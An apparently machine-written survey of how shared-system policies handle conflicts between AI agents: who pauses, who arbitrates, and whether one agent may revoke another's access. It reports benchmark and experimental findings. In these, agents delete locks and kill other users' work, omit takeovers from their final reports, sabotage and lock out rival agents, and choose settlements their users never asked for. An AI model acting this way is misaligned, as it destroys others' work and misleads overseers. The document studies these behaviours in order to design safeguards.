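# Conflict-resolution policy for AI agents: who pauses, who arbitrates, and whether one agent may revoke another's access

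## What a conflict between agents is and what a policy must decide

A conflict-resolution policy for AI agents is a set of rules for when two agents in the same computer system need things that cannot both happen. An agent is a program built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that completes a task by taking actions in a computer system over many steps. Companies and public bodies now run agents that edit code, maintain databases, book rooms and place orders, and often run several at once on the same machines.

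### Agents, permissions and shared systems

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans a step, acts with the available tools, observes the result and repeats. The model does the planning, and the software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into commands and feeds the results back. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user after each answer, an agent keeps going. When a command fails, it will often try another way to reach the same goal, which matters a good deal when the obstacle is another agent's work. An enforcement layer is software outside the agent that carries out or blocks its actions and that the agent cannot alter.

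An agent needs permission before it can use a database or a mailbox. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the usual ways to grant it. An administrator can give the agent its own identity with rights attached, much as for a new employee. A server can issue it a token, a piece of data that the agent sends with each request to prove what it may do. Or a user can delegate some of their own rights so that the agent acts on their behalf. Rights can also pass from one holder to the next, as when a company grants them to a team, the team to an agent, and the agent to a helper agent it has started. The delegation chain is the record of who granted a permission to whom, from the first owner down to the agent using it.

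Good security practice gives each program only the rights its job requires. Booth and colleagues leave open how to do this for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Organisations often grant too many rights, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. One of its examples is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Two agents with narrow rights can seldom damage each other's work, but administrator rights would let them do so with one command.

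Agents end up on the same system for ordinary reasons, such as several teams needing the same customer database and each giving its own agent its own task. Reid and colleagues also expect more contact between agents from different companies as suppliers and customers deploy them. Testing each agent alone does not cover these interactions. Solomon (2026), summarising Reid and colleagues' study for Australian organisations in *When AI agents interact*, warns that a collection of safe agents is not the same as a safe system.

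### Four kinds of conflict

Two agents can conflict when both need the same resource. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test cases in which agents conflict, gives the example of an agent that has just downloaded a large dataset. A second agent, asked to install a package, finds the disk full and clears the Downloads folder. The agent or task already using the resource is the incumbent, and the agent that arrives later is the newcomer. Xie and colleagues define a conflict as C_A + C_B > C_R, where C_A is the amount the incumbent occupies, C_B is the amount the newcomer requires, and C_R is the total. A lock or a network port has no amount, so two claims on it conflict when they can't coexist. Sharing a resource is not enough to count as a conflict. The newcomer's task must work when the resource is free, fail or fall short while a healthy incumbent holds it, and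 work again after the incumbent releases it. A policy could use this test unchanged, since it excludes tasks that would fail even without the incumbent.

When agents serve competing customers, scarcity also raises a question of fairness. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of well-resourced users whose agents keep taking the available appointment slots, and suggests caps or priority queues.

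Two agents may have incompatible goals. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated local power network with one agent told to cut costs and another told to keep reserves for an outage. At the 19th hour of the simulated day, the cost agent would ideally have discharged the batteries at 337.5 kilowatts, while the reserve agent would ideally have charged them at the same rate. Taking turns would not help much, because each agent would undo what the other had just done. Somebody has to decide how much money a given amount of reserve is worth.

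Two agents may assert different facts. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from contradictory reports, describes an agent that reads an out-of-date cache, reports a new software release as successful and urges sending customer traffic to it, while live measurements show the release failing its health checks. This kind of dispute has a right answer and should be settled by checking the facts directly.

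Finally, two agents may each act as though they had final authority. Suppose a security team has told its agent to decide which connections the company firewall allows, and a network team has told its own agent the same. The agents may agree on every fact about the firewall and still need a ruling on which team's instruction counts. Technical rights can't settle this because, as Xie and colleagues point out, the operating-system privileges that let an agent stop a task do not establish who owns the task or whether stopping it is authorised.

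### Where conflicts come from

*Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what causes conflicts between agents. It is an internet draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the Internet. The draft is an individual submission from June with no formal standing, and it expires on 12 December 2026 unless renewed. It covers agents that run phone and data networks, but most of its reasoning applies to any shared system.

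Janz and colleagues say that two agents can conflict only where both can affect the same equipment, resources or objectives. They add that an agent that only observes and reports cannot conflict with another directly, and its mistakes matter when another agent acts on them. A disagreement over facts is therefore a conflict only so far as it leads agents towards different actions. A policy's rules on stopping need to cover agents that can change things, and they apply to a reporting agent indirectly, through whoever relies on its reports.

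They sort clashes between actions into five classes.

| Class | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | One instruction caps a cell's throughput below 5 megabits per second; another demands more than 8 | Refuse a request, return it to its owner, or apply a priority rule |
| Soft contradiction | A minimum bandwidth against a maximum cost | Balance, negotiate or price |
| Action and ordering | Two changes to one device, where the result depends on which comes first | Put them in sequence |
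| Impact-level | An antenna tilt improves coverage; a power-saving feature elsewhere cancels the gain | Simulate beforehand or assess afterwards |
| Intent versus non-intent | An agent's change runs into a setting that someone made by hand | Apply precedence, or restate the setting as a goal |

None of the five is a dispute over authority. The last comes closest, but there the agent faces a fixed setting and has no other party to bargain with. Poudel and colleagues list fragmented authority among the recurring causes of conflict, along with misaligned goals, competition for resources, partial information and bad timing. A policy that took its categories only from the draft would not cover a case where two teams claim the same server.

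Janz and colleagues think the choice of remedy usually depends less on a conflict's class than on whether it can be found by comparing the two plans or emerges only when the system tries to carry out all the plans together. Their example of the second kind is an operator enlarging a network "slice", a share of capacity reserved for one service. The radio controller reacts within a fraction of a second and has already taken capacity from a neighbouring slice, while the controller for the transport links takes seconds to minutes to adjust. Meanwhile, admission control is letting in users up to the new limit. Each function works correctly, but the neighbouring slice misses its delay target until they all catch up.

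*Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination* (2026), the same authors' slides for presenting the draft in Vienna, classifies soft and impact-level conflicts as mostly emergent and calls them the dominant cases in live operation. The slides give no counts, and the slice example is constructed, so how dominant these conflicts are remains a matter of engineering judgement. Even so, a policy that only checks plans in advance leaves some conflicts to surface halfway through a task, and it needs a rule for those too.

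### Honest conflict, misconduct and compromise

In an honest conflict, both agents are following legitimate instructions and staying within them, and both tasks still need doing. The sensible response is for one agent to pause with its work intact and resume later.

Misconduct differs from an honest conflict because an agent oversteps its instructions or limits to get its task done. In an example from the Australian guidance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they need reboots. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a real case that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant asked to book gym classes reserved them outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not reverse the removal. Two people wanting the same place is an honest conflict, but the assistant committed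 misconduct by removing one of them, even though the user never asked it to and no attacker was involved. Making the assistant wait would not have been enough, because someone also had to repair the harm and find out why the assistant could edit other customers' bookings.

An agent is compromised when an outsider is steering it. The guidance describes an attacker who breaks into a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", because someone with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to do the work. When an agent is compromised, waiting for a ruling gives the attacker more time, and the agent's own account is largely unreliable, so the priority is to cut off access and investigate afterwards. Doing the same in an honest conflict would leave work half-finished and penalise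 a team that did nothing wrong.

An honest conflict and an attack can look identical to the other agent. A restart that kills a running job may be maintenance or sabotage. Checking the logs may not settle the question quickly, because in the procurement scenario the attacker's actions appear under the trusted agent's name. Since a policy's first step cannot depend on knowing which case it is, that step must do little damage if the conflict proves honest and still limit an attacker if it does not.

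### Common and separate principals

A principal is the person, team or organisation for whom an agent acts and who answers for it. (Security engineers also use the word for any identity that can log in, and the Australian guidance applies it to the agent itself.) *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating agents of different owners, explains why the number of principals matters. A principal can end any dispute among its own agents by deciding it. When the agents answer to independent principals, nobody has that authority, so the principals have to reach an agreement, follow a rule they adopted beforehand, or use an arbiter they both accept. Each side also has less reason to trust what the other's agent reports, and needs records it can check for itself.

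Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction, using three tiers. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations operate under agreed rules. The third is the open internet, where there is no central authority and a company may not even know who is responsible for an agent it encounters.

These definitions do not separate every case cleanly. Qian and colleagues' main example is two engineers on the same software team, Alice and Bob, whose agents edit the same login code. They treat it as a case with nobody in charge, but two engineers on one team normally have a manager. Alice and Bob lack a manager who knows about the clash in time. A more workable test is to follow both delegation chains upwards. If they meet, a common principal exists, and the practical problem is reaching that person before the damage happens. If they never meet, escalation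 (passing the dispute to a person or body with more authority) will reach the top of each organisation without settling the dispute.

### The orders database

At 14:00, agent A, run by a company's payments team, starts a 40-minute migration that changes the structure of the customer orders table and rewrites the existing rows to fit. At 14:10, agent B, run by the platform team that maintains the company's servers, receives an instruction to upgrade the database server that holds the table. The upgrade requires a restart. Both agents have administrator rights on the server, and nobody has told either agent about the other.

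A is the incumbent, with 30 minutes of work left, and B is the newcomer. If B restarts the server immediately, A loses its connection. Depending on how the payments team built the migration, the database will then either undo ten minutes of work or keep a table that is partly in the old form and partly in the new. If B waits until 14:40, the upgrade is delayed by half an hour, which is trivial for a routine upgrade but possibly serious for one that closes a security hole someone is already exploiting.

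This is an honest conflict over one resource, which Janz and colleagues would call an ordering conflict. Running the migration and then the upgrade works, the reverse order probably works, and running both at once does not. Anyone comparing the two plans would have seen the conflict, but no one had both. It could easily become a dispute about authority if the platform team maintains that restarts are its decision and the payments team maintains that nobody touches the orders table during a migration. If B checks for running jobs and gets an out-of-date answer, the dispute is also about facts. The two delegation chains do at least meet somewhere in the company's management.

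### The four decisions

A policy has to assign four decisions, preferably before 14:10.

A policy must decide which agent pauses. A pause is a temporary stop after which the agent can continue from where it was, so killing A's migration does not count as one. A freeze blocks all changes to the contested resource, whichever agent attempts them. A lease is a right to use a resource that ends automatically at a stated time unless renewed. If A had held a lease on the server until 14:40, B's instruction would have conflicted with it. Without any rule, the outcome depends on which agent acts more drastically. Xie and colleagues found that agents finished their own task to the detriment of the incumbent's in 44.5% of test runs.

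The policy must also specify what evidence to keep. For the orders database, that would include how far the migration had progressed, the commands each agent had issued, and the instructions and delegation chain behind them. Some of this evidence may not survive a restart, so the decision must come before anyone changes anything.

A policy must also name an arbiter, the person, rule or program that settles the dispute. The arbiter could be a rule that running migrations finish first, a scheduling program, or the on-call database engineer. If it is the engineer, the policy also needs a fallback for when the engineer does not answer the phone.

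The last decision is who may take access away. Suspension is a reversible block on an agent's permissions for a limited time. Revocation withdraws a permission or credential entirely, so restoring it requires a new grant. The platform team's managers might reasonably revoke B's rights, and the payments team's managers might reasonably revoke A's. The contested case is peer revocation, in which one agent revokes another's access although it did not grant that access and has no authority over the other agent. B could do this at 14:11, because an administrator can usually disable another administrator's account, but its permissions don't settle whether it should.

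## What agents do when no rule tells them how to settle a conflict

In the orders database example, agent B has no guidance about the migration that its restart would interrupt. Researchers published two experiments in 2026 on what agents do in roughly that position. ClashBench, from September, gives one agent a task that needs a resource an ordinary program is already using. That program cannot respond, so the benchmark measures a one-sided decision. In August, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported on an experiment in which three agents with incompatible instructions worked on the same software for four hours and could retaliate against each other.

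### How ClashBench stages a conflict

Xie and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to build the test cases. Each case runs in a container, a sealed environment that works like a separate computer. The container holds an incumbent doing measurable work and a request for the agent to carry out. The agent can't access the two grading programs, one of which checks whether the requested task succeeded and the other whether the incumbent is still healthy.

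Before a case entered the benchmark, a trial run had to confirm that it met the researchers' test for a genuine conflict and that the incumbent worked. Otherwise, an incumbent that was already broken would look as if the agent had broken it. A test agent then ran the whole case to confirm that everything started, both graders returned results and the grading files stayed hidden. If a case failed at any point, the model that built it received the evidence and had up to five rounds to repair it.

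The finished set has 268 cases covering 55 types of resource. Of these, 248 involve conflicts over computer resources such as network ports, file locks, disk space and graphics processors. The other 20 come from daily life and involve resources such as a meeting room, a family car and a laundry room. The researchers tested 30 combinations of 17 models and three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode). The agents had enough privileges to stop the incumbent and could run commands without approval. In the default condition, they received no instructions about other work on the machine.

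Xie and colleagues use two main measures. The deliberate interference rate is the share of runs in which the agent knowingly acted against the incumbent or the resource it held, whether or not the attempt worked. Another AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, judges this from the full record of the run and must cite evidence. Accidental damage, waiting and harmless workarounds do not count. The successful preemption rate is the share of runs in which the requested task succeeded and the incumbent failed its health check, an outcome also called "takeover". Fixed rules determine this, regardless of what the agent meant to do.

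Deliberate interference and takeover can each occur without the other. If agent B ordered the restart and the database server rejected the command, that would be deliberate interference without a takeover. If B's upgrade files filled the disk and crashed the migration, and the upgrade then went through, that would be a takeover without deliberate interference.

### How often agents took the resource

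Agents interfered deliberately in 57.1% of default runs, and 44.5% of them ended in a takeover. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code did best, with 31.6% interference and 25.2% takeovers. Qwen3.8-Max in the same program did worst, at 70.2% and 61.2%. An organisation could more than halve its takeovers by switching from Qwen3.8-Max to Claude Sonnet 5, but it would still lose the incumbent's work in about a quarter of conflicts like these.

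More capable models did not reliably interfere less. In Claude Code, the small Qwen3.5-9B interfered in 61.4% of runs and completed a takeover in 41.0%. Qwen3.8-Max interfered somewhat more often and took over much more often. A plausible reason is that a takeover counts only if the requested task succeeds, and the stronger model more often finishes what it starts, including that task.

The kind of resource made a large difference.

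| Kind of conflict | Examples | Deliberate interference | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name collision: only one task can hold a given name, path or slot | Network port, meeting room | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Passive overwrite: a newcomer can replace shared data without getting an error | Configuration file, grocery order | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Lease or lock: the incumbent has an explicit claim | Database write lock, laundry room | 52.5% | 54.5% |
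| Quota exhaustion: too little of a finite pool is left | Disk space, software licences | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Elastic capacity: both tasks can run, but more slowly | Processor time, network bandwidth | 27.3% | 13.9% |

Agents did the least harm when both tasks could keep running together, even if poorly. The results for locks are the most awkward for a policy writer, because a lock is meant to tell newcomers to stay away, yet more than half of the runs with locks ended in a takeover. An agent with administrator rights can usually delete a lock, so the lock works only if the agent chooses to respect it. Takeovers of locked resources were also slightly more common than deliberate interference with them, so some incumbents failed in runs where the judge found no deliberate act against them.

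At least one takeover occurred in 203 of the 268 cases and in 47 of the 55 resource types, so a few badly designed cases do not account for the totals. The daily-life cases had a lower takeover rate, 26.9%, but 16 of those 20 cases had at least one.

### Noticing the conflict, reporting it and asking

Most of the agents that interfered knew that something else was using the resource. Of the runs with deliberate interference, 77.7% contained explicit recognition of the conflict. Agents explicitly identified the conflict in 64.7% of all runs and interfered in 68.5% of those, compared with 36.1% of the runs with no recorded recognition. Part of this gap probably arises because an agent has to find the incumbent before it can act against it. Giving agents better ways to detect each other's work would not, by itself, stop most of the interference.

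Agents that knew a process was holding a resource did not necessarily know whose process it was or how much it mattered, and they often made a convenient guess. One agent was due to write a file at a location where a live audio recorder was still adding data. It had seen the existing file's size, called the file "a stale 148000-frame placeholder" and replaced it. Another found a live lock on a code repository, wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", and deleted it. A third suspended the processes already using the resource, described this as less destructive than the alternatives, and resumed them later. This was close to what a sensible policy might require, except that the agent had given itself the authority to decide. Xie and colleagues offer these as individual examples and did not count how often agents play down their actions like this.

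Agents that told the user about a conflict seldom waited for an answer. In 65.6% of the runs where the agent reported the conflict, it interfered before the user could decide, and in 19.4% it stopped and left the decision to the user. Many takeovers would therefore comply with a rule that agents must "notify the user of conflicts". The rule must require the agent to stop, ask, and do nothing to the incumbent until someone with the authority to decide has replied.

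The agent program also affected individual decisions. With the same model and case, runs in Claude Code and OpenCode differed on whether to interfere in 17.9% of comparisons, though the programs' average interference rates were only 1.5 percentage points apart. In one case, Claude Code refused to stop the incumbent without authorisation, but OpenCode stopped it. Some of this may be chance, since most comparisons use only one run per program and a second run might turn out differently. Either way, one good result for a model in one program is weak evidence about what it will do in another.

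### What the final report left out

Xie and colleagues next looked at the runs in which an agent deliberately interfered and completed a takeover, and checked whether its last message to the user mentioned this. In 31.9% of these runs, the message announced success and mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. The researchers counted even a vague phrase such as "freed the occupied resource" as disclosure.

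In one of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had to train a model on a graphics processor that another service was using. Partway through, it wrote that it would stop the service "gracefully". Its final message listed the training losses, memory use and location of the output files, but did not mention the service. In another run, Qwen3.8-Max needed an eight-seat room for a client meeting. It cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get one, then reported that it had booked the room and sent the invitations.

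Xie and colleagues call this "deceptive concealment", a stronger term than their test supports. The judge looked for an omission but could not establish a motive, and it did not count messages earlier in the run as disclosure, even if the user could see them. The motive hardly matters to the owner of the lost work. The final report goes to whoever requested the new task, who may have no connection with the incumbent, so even a frank report may not reach the person who needs it. In the orders database example, the platform team might read that the upgrade had succeeded while the payments team tried to work out why its migration had stopped.

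### The effect of one added instruction

The researchers added a short note to each agent's standing instructions and repeated the runs. In one version, they told the agent that the container was shared and asked it to avoid affecting existing work. In another, they authorised the agent to stop local processes if the task required it.

The request for care lowered deliberate interference by 6.9 percentage points and takeovers by 5.9, leaving them at 49.9% and 38.2%. Permission to stop processes raised interference by 7.7 points and takeovers by 6.1. Neither version much changed how often agents recognised a conflict, but both changed what agents did next. Agents handed the decision to the user somewhat more often with the request for care (up 4.9 points) and less often with permission (down 3.5). Omission from the final report stayed at about a third in every condition.

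Some effects were much larger than these averages suggest. With the request for care, Claude Sonnet 5's interference fell from 61% to 20% in name collisions and from 18% to 1% in conflicts over a finite pool. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, interference dropped from 56% to 19% over finite pools, but only from 83% to 76% in name collisions. GLM-5.3 in Claude Code hardly changed on finite pools, at 58% before and 59% after. Such a sentence is easy to add and greatly reduces interference with some models, but nobody should rely on it without testing the particular model. An instruction about intentions also cannot prevent unintended damage, and even Claude Sonnet 5 still took over locked resources in 16% of runs, although the judge found no deliberate interference in that category.

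Permission deserves more caution than its modest average effect suggests. Many organisations will want to let agents restart stuck processes, but a general authorisation to do so will probably also make agents more willing to stop work that is running properly.

These percentages do not estimate how often agents destroy each other's work in practice, because every ClashBench case contains a conflict by design and runs on a single machine, with broad privileges and no approval step. Most combinations of case and condition were run only once, which is adequate for averages over thousands of runs but poor for judging any single case. The researchers checked 50 of the AI judge's decisions on interference and 50 on omissions by hand, and found 98% and 100% correct. Samples of that size cannot rule out an error rate of several per cent, but errors on that scale would not change the overall picture,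 and the takeover rate does not depend on an AI judge.

Interference is not always easy to distinguish from obedience. In one run, the user asked for a new signing key to be put in place, and Claude Sonnet 5 broke a live service that still used the old key by doing so. Many engineers would blame the request as much as the agent.

### Three agents and three programming languages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents came into conflict with each other. In each episode, researchers started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They told each copy to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). None of the copies knew about the others at first. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes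 per model.

The conflict began without malice, but with every model tested, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose and responded with sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down rival work, and disguised their own software as something harmless or as a rival's. At the start, their only evidence of hostility would have been that their changes kept disappearing, which would also happen to two colleagues with clashing instructions.

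Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: force, if one agent locked the others out; passivity, if all but one gave up; truce, if all three agreed on a way to stop; and never settled. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the newer Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce.

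That figure is encouraging, but it describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counted these runs as truces, though a user whose agent had temporarily lost access might not. Anthropic also warns that models better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force sooner. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' administrator rights and noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable. The dispute over whether agents may revoke each other's access involves much the same trade-off.

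In the better truces, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and no ill will. They left written apologies, removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. A policy should require something close to this. The agents did it without a policy, but only after doing damage.

Some Mythos 5 agents instead arranged a contest in which each language got its own version of the program and the fastest would win. The Rust agent favoured the idea partly because it expected Rust to win. In its private reasoning, it called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be picking favourable measurements. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely and abandoned their instructions.

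*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that the agents made a deal that dropped the requests of two of the three users. But two of the three migrations had to fail, so that loss alone is weak evidence against the contest. A stronger objection is that the agents chose the test. No user had asked for the fastest version. A team might want Go because its engineers already know it, which a speed contest doesn't measure. A contest is a reasonable way to settle the dispute if the principals agree to it and choose what to measure. When the agents set it up themselves, they take a decision that belonged to the people who instructed them, and the calm ending makes it less likely that anyone will notice.

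The commentary also lists the limits of the evidence. Anthropic tested only Claude models and published a blog post without a full paper or code. Its researchers deliberately assigned the clashing tasks and gave the agents full administrator rights. They said the idea came from behaviour seen in real deployments but described no specific case. According to the commentary, clashing tasks and such broad rights rarely occur together in normal use. This may understate how often they do, since the Australian guidance warns that organisations often grant agents more rights than they need. Anthropic also used three copies of one model, which may understand each other's reasoning unusually well or all escalate at the same moment. In a separate game that rewarded cooperation, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

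### Crowding and avoidance

Agents without rules can also ruin a shared resource even when none is hostile. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. Each tried to get its own jobs in by sending about 30 requests a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. A limit on how often each agent may send requests would have helped, but a policy that only forbids interference would not have, because no agent had attacked another.

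Agents sometimes avoid conflict by working on separate things. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files and proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but completed few of them, often because the changes clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still had a high acceptance rate. Dividing up the work is a good solution where it is possible, as it often is with source code, but it helps little when two teams need the same database table.

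### Replications and real cases

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment. The nearest study, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026), gives coding agents separate requirements for the same code without telling them about each other. Its contradictory requirements clash if the two pieces of work are simply merged, but a careful solution can satisfy both. The study therefore tests whether agents can find a compromise, whereas no compromise was possible in Anthropic's three migrations.

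In October, *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examined a main agent that started helper agents and divided a long programming job among them. Some helpers overwrote files that others were using. In one task, two helpers each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their own tests. Although all the helpers were working towards the same goal, they needed separate folders to avoid damaging each other's work.

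Operators' accounts of real losses mostly resemble those accidents. In *claude code ate my repo*, spikelab describes ten agent sessions sharing one code repository, including the staging area where Git collects changes for the next commit. A commit that nobody had asked for then deleted 876 files. In *Concurrent autoiter sessions force-pushed each other*, 孫昊 reports that one agent's upload overwrote another's, removing four files and 30 minutes of work until the operator restored them. In a bug report for the coding program Cursor, *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a user complains that helper agents overwrote each other's edits. The clean-up reportedly also erased earlier work that nobody had yet saved to the repository.

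Two better-known cases involve agents that stopped other work on purpose. In January 2026, the programmer Steve Yegge's *Gas Town Emergency User Manual* described a fault in Gas Town, his system for running many coding agents at once. A supervising agent called the Deacon, which was supposed to clear away stalled workers, misjudged which ones had stalled and killed whole groups in the middle of their tasks. Finding the cause took close to a week. The Deacon had authority over the workers, so this was a supervisor's error of judgement rather than a conflict between equals. It made the same mistake as the ClashBench agent that took a live recording for a stale file.

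Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks, records a case in which an agent ended other users' jobs even though they did not conflict with its task. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended all similar evaluations, including those of every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. It acted more broadly than it needed to, and its access rights allowed it to do so.

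None of these accounts shows two agents from different teams knowingly fighting over a resource, the way agents did in Anthropic's experiment. The gym-booking assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list comes closer, but the other party was a person. The prominent incidents of the past year don't show such a conflict either. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reviews three of them, and in all three the agents worked together on something harmful.

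Open conflict between agents may therefore be rare so far, but the absence of reports is weak evidence of that. A job that another agent has killed can look like an ordinary crash, and in the ClashBench audit about a third of takeovers went unmentioned in the final message. Even Yegge, who built the system and was looking for the culprit, needed days to find it. Buyers also cannot easily look up how a given model behaves toward other agents, because, as Anderson points out, developers' system cards contain almost no tests of agents interacting.

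## Choosing which agent pauses

A rule about who pauses helps only if something detects the conflict while both agents' work is still intact. Database engineers have dealt with detecting conflicts and deciding who pauses since the 1970s, and most proposals for AI agents adapt their methods. Adapting them can be hard because a database operation takes milliseconds and is usually simple to undo, while an agent may work for hours and take actions that are hard to undo, such as sending emails.

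### Detecting a conflict before it does damage

Conflicts can be detected earliest when agents declare what they intend to do. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement layer in which every tool has a declared footprint, the set of objects it reads and the set it writes. Two actions conflict if either writes to an object that the other reads or writes, so two reads never conflict.

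The comparison should include reads as well as writes, because agents can damage each other's work without writing to the same thing. In one of Lyu and colleagues' test runs, agent A had to repair every service running a faulty software version, and agent B had to create a trial copy of one of those services. B looked up the version before A had repaired it, and A listed the services before B's copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version. Their writes never overlapped, so a check on writes alone would have missed the conflict.

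Some systems also compare the meaning of the proposed changes. In *OpenKedge* (2026), software works out what each proposal would make true and looks for pairs of outcomes that can't both hold. Two changes to the same resource can go ahead if they are compatible. The protocol by Qian and colleagues also has agents announce their plans before changing anything.

Declarations are often too broad or incomplete. *Two Phase Locking*, a chapter of Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman's 1987 database textbook, describes a program that reads x and then, depending on its value, reads either y or z. The program has to declare all three, so it may hold up other programs over data it never uses. The problem is worse with agents, since they often search an entire code repository before deciding what to change. Undeclared access is a bigger problem. Lyu and colleagues cite a system that could not detect 74%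 of its agents' reads in a coding test. An unrestricted command line doesn't show what an agent reads or writes, so an agent with one can bypass the whole scheme.

Locks catch some conflicts that nobody declared. Before an agent uses an object, it must obtain a lock from a lock manager, the software that grants and releases locks. Several agents can hold read locks on one object, but a write lock excludes all other agents. The conflict appears when the second agent requests its lock, before it has touched the object. The lock manager must be part of the enforcement layer, because ClashBench agents with enough privileges deleted locks.

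The last opportunity is just before a write takes effect. The agent works without locks, and the software then checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. For shared code, Microsoft's *Detect and resolve conflicts using GitHub-native arbitration* recommends a trial merge as a required check. This finds edits to the same lines but misses changes that merge cleanly but fail when combined. Late checks also waste work. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model may reason for minutes between looking at a file and changing it, long enough for other agents to make its information out of date.

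Even so, late checks can be worthwhile. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system that scored 63.3% when each agent had its own copy of the files and the software checked the results at the merge. Without separate copies, it scored 55.5%, slightly below the 57.2% of a single agent. But agents can't each have their own copy of a live database server, so the orders database needs declarations or locks.

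### The newcomer yields

The simplest rule is that the second agent to arrive waits. This protects work already under way and requires only a record of arrival times. Agents won't reliably follow the rule unprompted, given how often newcomers displaced incumbents in Xie and colleagues' tests. *LeaseGuard* (2026) therefore enforces it in software. The software reads the right to displace an incumbent from the resource's own record rather than inferring it from an agent's intentions or general privileges. It also checks whether the incumbent is healthy, so a crashed task doesn't have to block everyone else.

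An agent could exploit this rule by claiming more resources than it needs, early on, and holding on to them. Taking locks away from inactive agents would partly remedy this. Google's Spanner database may do so when a client has been inactive for a long time, according to Google Cloud's *Transactions overview*. Leases are a stronger remedy because they expire by themselves.

The rule gives a bad result when the agent that arrives second has an urgent task. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes one agent transcribing live speech into a document while another tidies the grammar. If the grammar agent gets the lock first and starts reformatting a paragraph, some of the speech may be lost, even though the grammar edits could have waited.

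### Both agents pause

Stopping both agents makes sense when nobody yet knows which of them is in the right, or whether an attacker controls one of them. It doesn't require judging the merits of the dispute, and it prevents either agent from changing the situation before the dispute is resolved.

It also gives every agent an easy way to halt every other. An agent with nothing urgent to do loses little by lodging a claim against a rival, and an attacker who controls one minor agent could stop far more important ones. Pausing can also do harm, for instance if it leaves a migration half-finished and customers unable to place orders. The rule also provides no way for the agents to resume work. It is best kept for conflicts that nobody can classify, with a short time limit and a named arbiter.

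### The lower-priority task yields

Principals can rank their tasks in advance. Amazon's cloud guidance, *Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, recommends settling disputes over resources by priority and keeping the rules in a central store, where administrators can correct them quickly. *AgentRM* (2026) uses three classes: messages from users, tasks that agents have started, and background maintenance. Principals also need a rule for ties. Yugabyte's *Concurrency control* describes a database mode in which a transaction (a group of operations that succeed or fail together) cancels itself if it conflicts with another of equal or higher priority.

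Ranking works well for the transcription example, but only if agents can't set their own rank, because they would probably rate their own tasks as urgent. Agents could also game automatic ranking. AgentRM starts every task in the top class and moves it down as it uses time and resources, so an agent might stay at the top by splitting a long job into many short ones.

Low-priority tasks may also never run, which engineers call starvation. AgentRM periodically promotes long-running tasks to prevent this. *Maestro* (2026), a scheduler for the computing jobs behind groups of agents, raises a background job's priority the longer it waits. When two jobs rank almost equally, small errors in the estimates can make them keep interrupting each other. To prevent this, Maestro interrupts a job only if the expected gain exceeds a threshold and enough time has passed since the last interruption.

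### The task that is cheaper to interrupt yields

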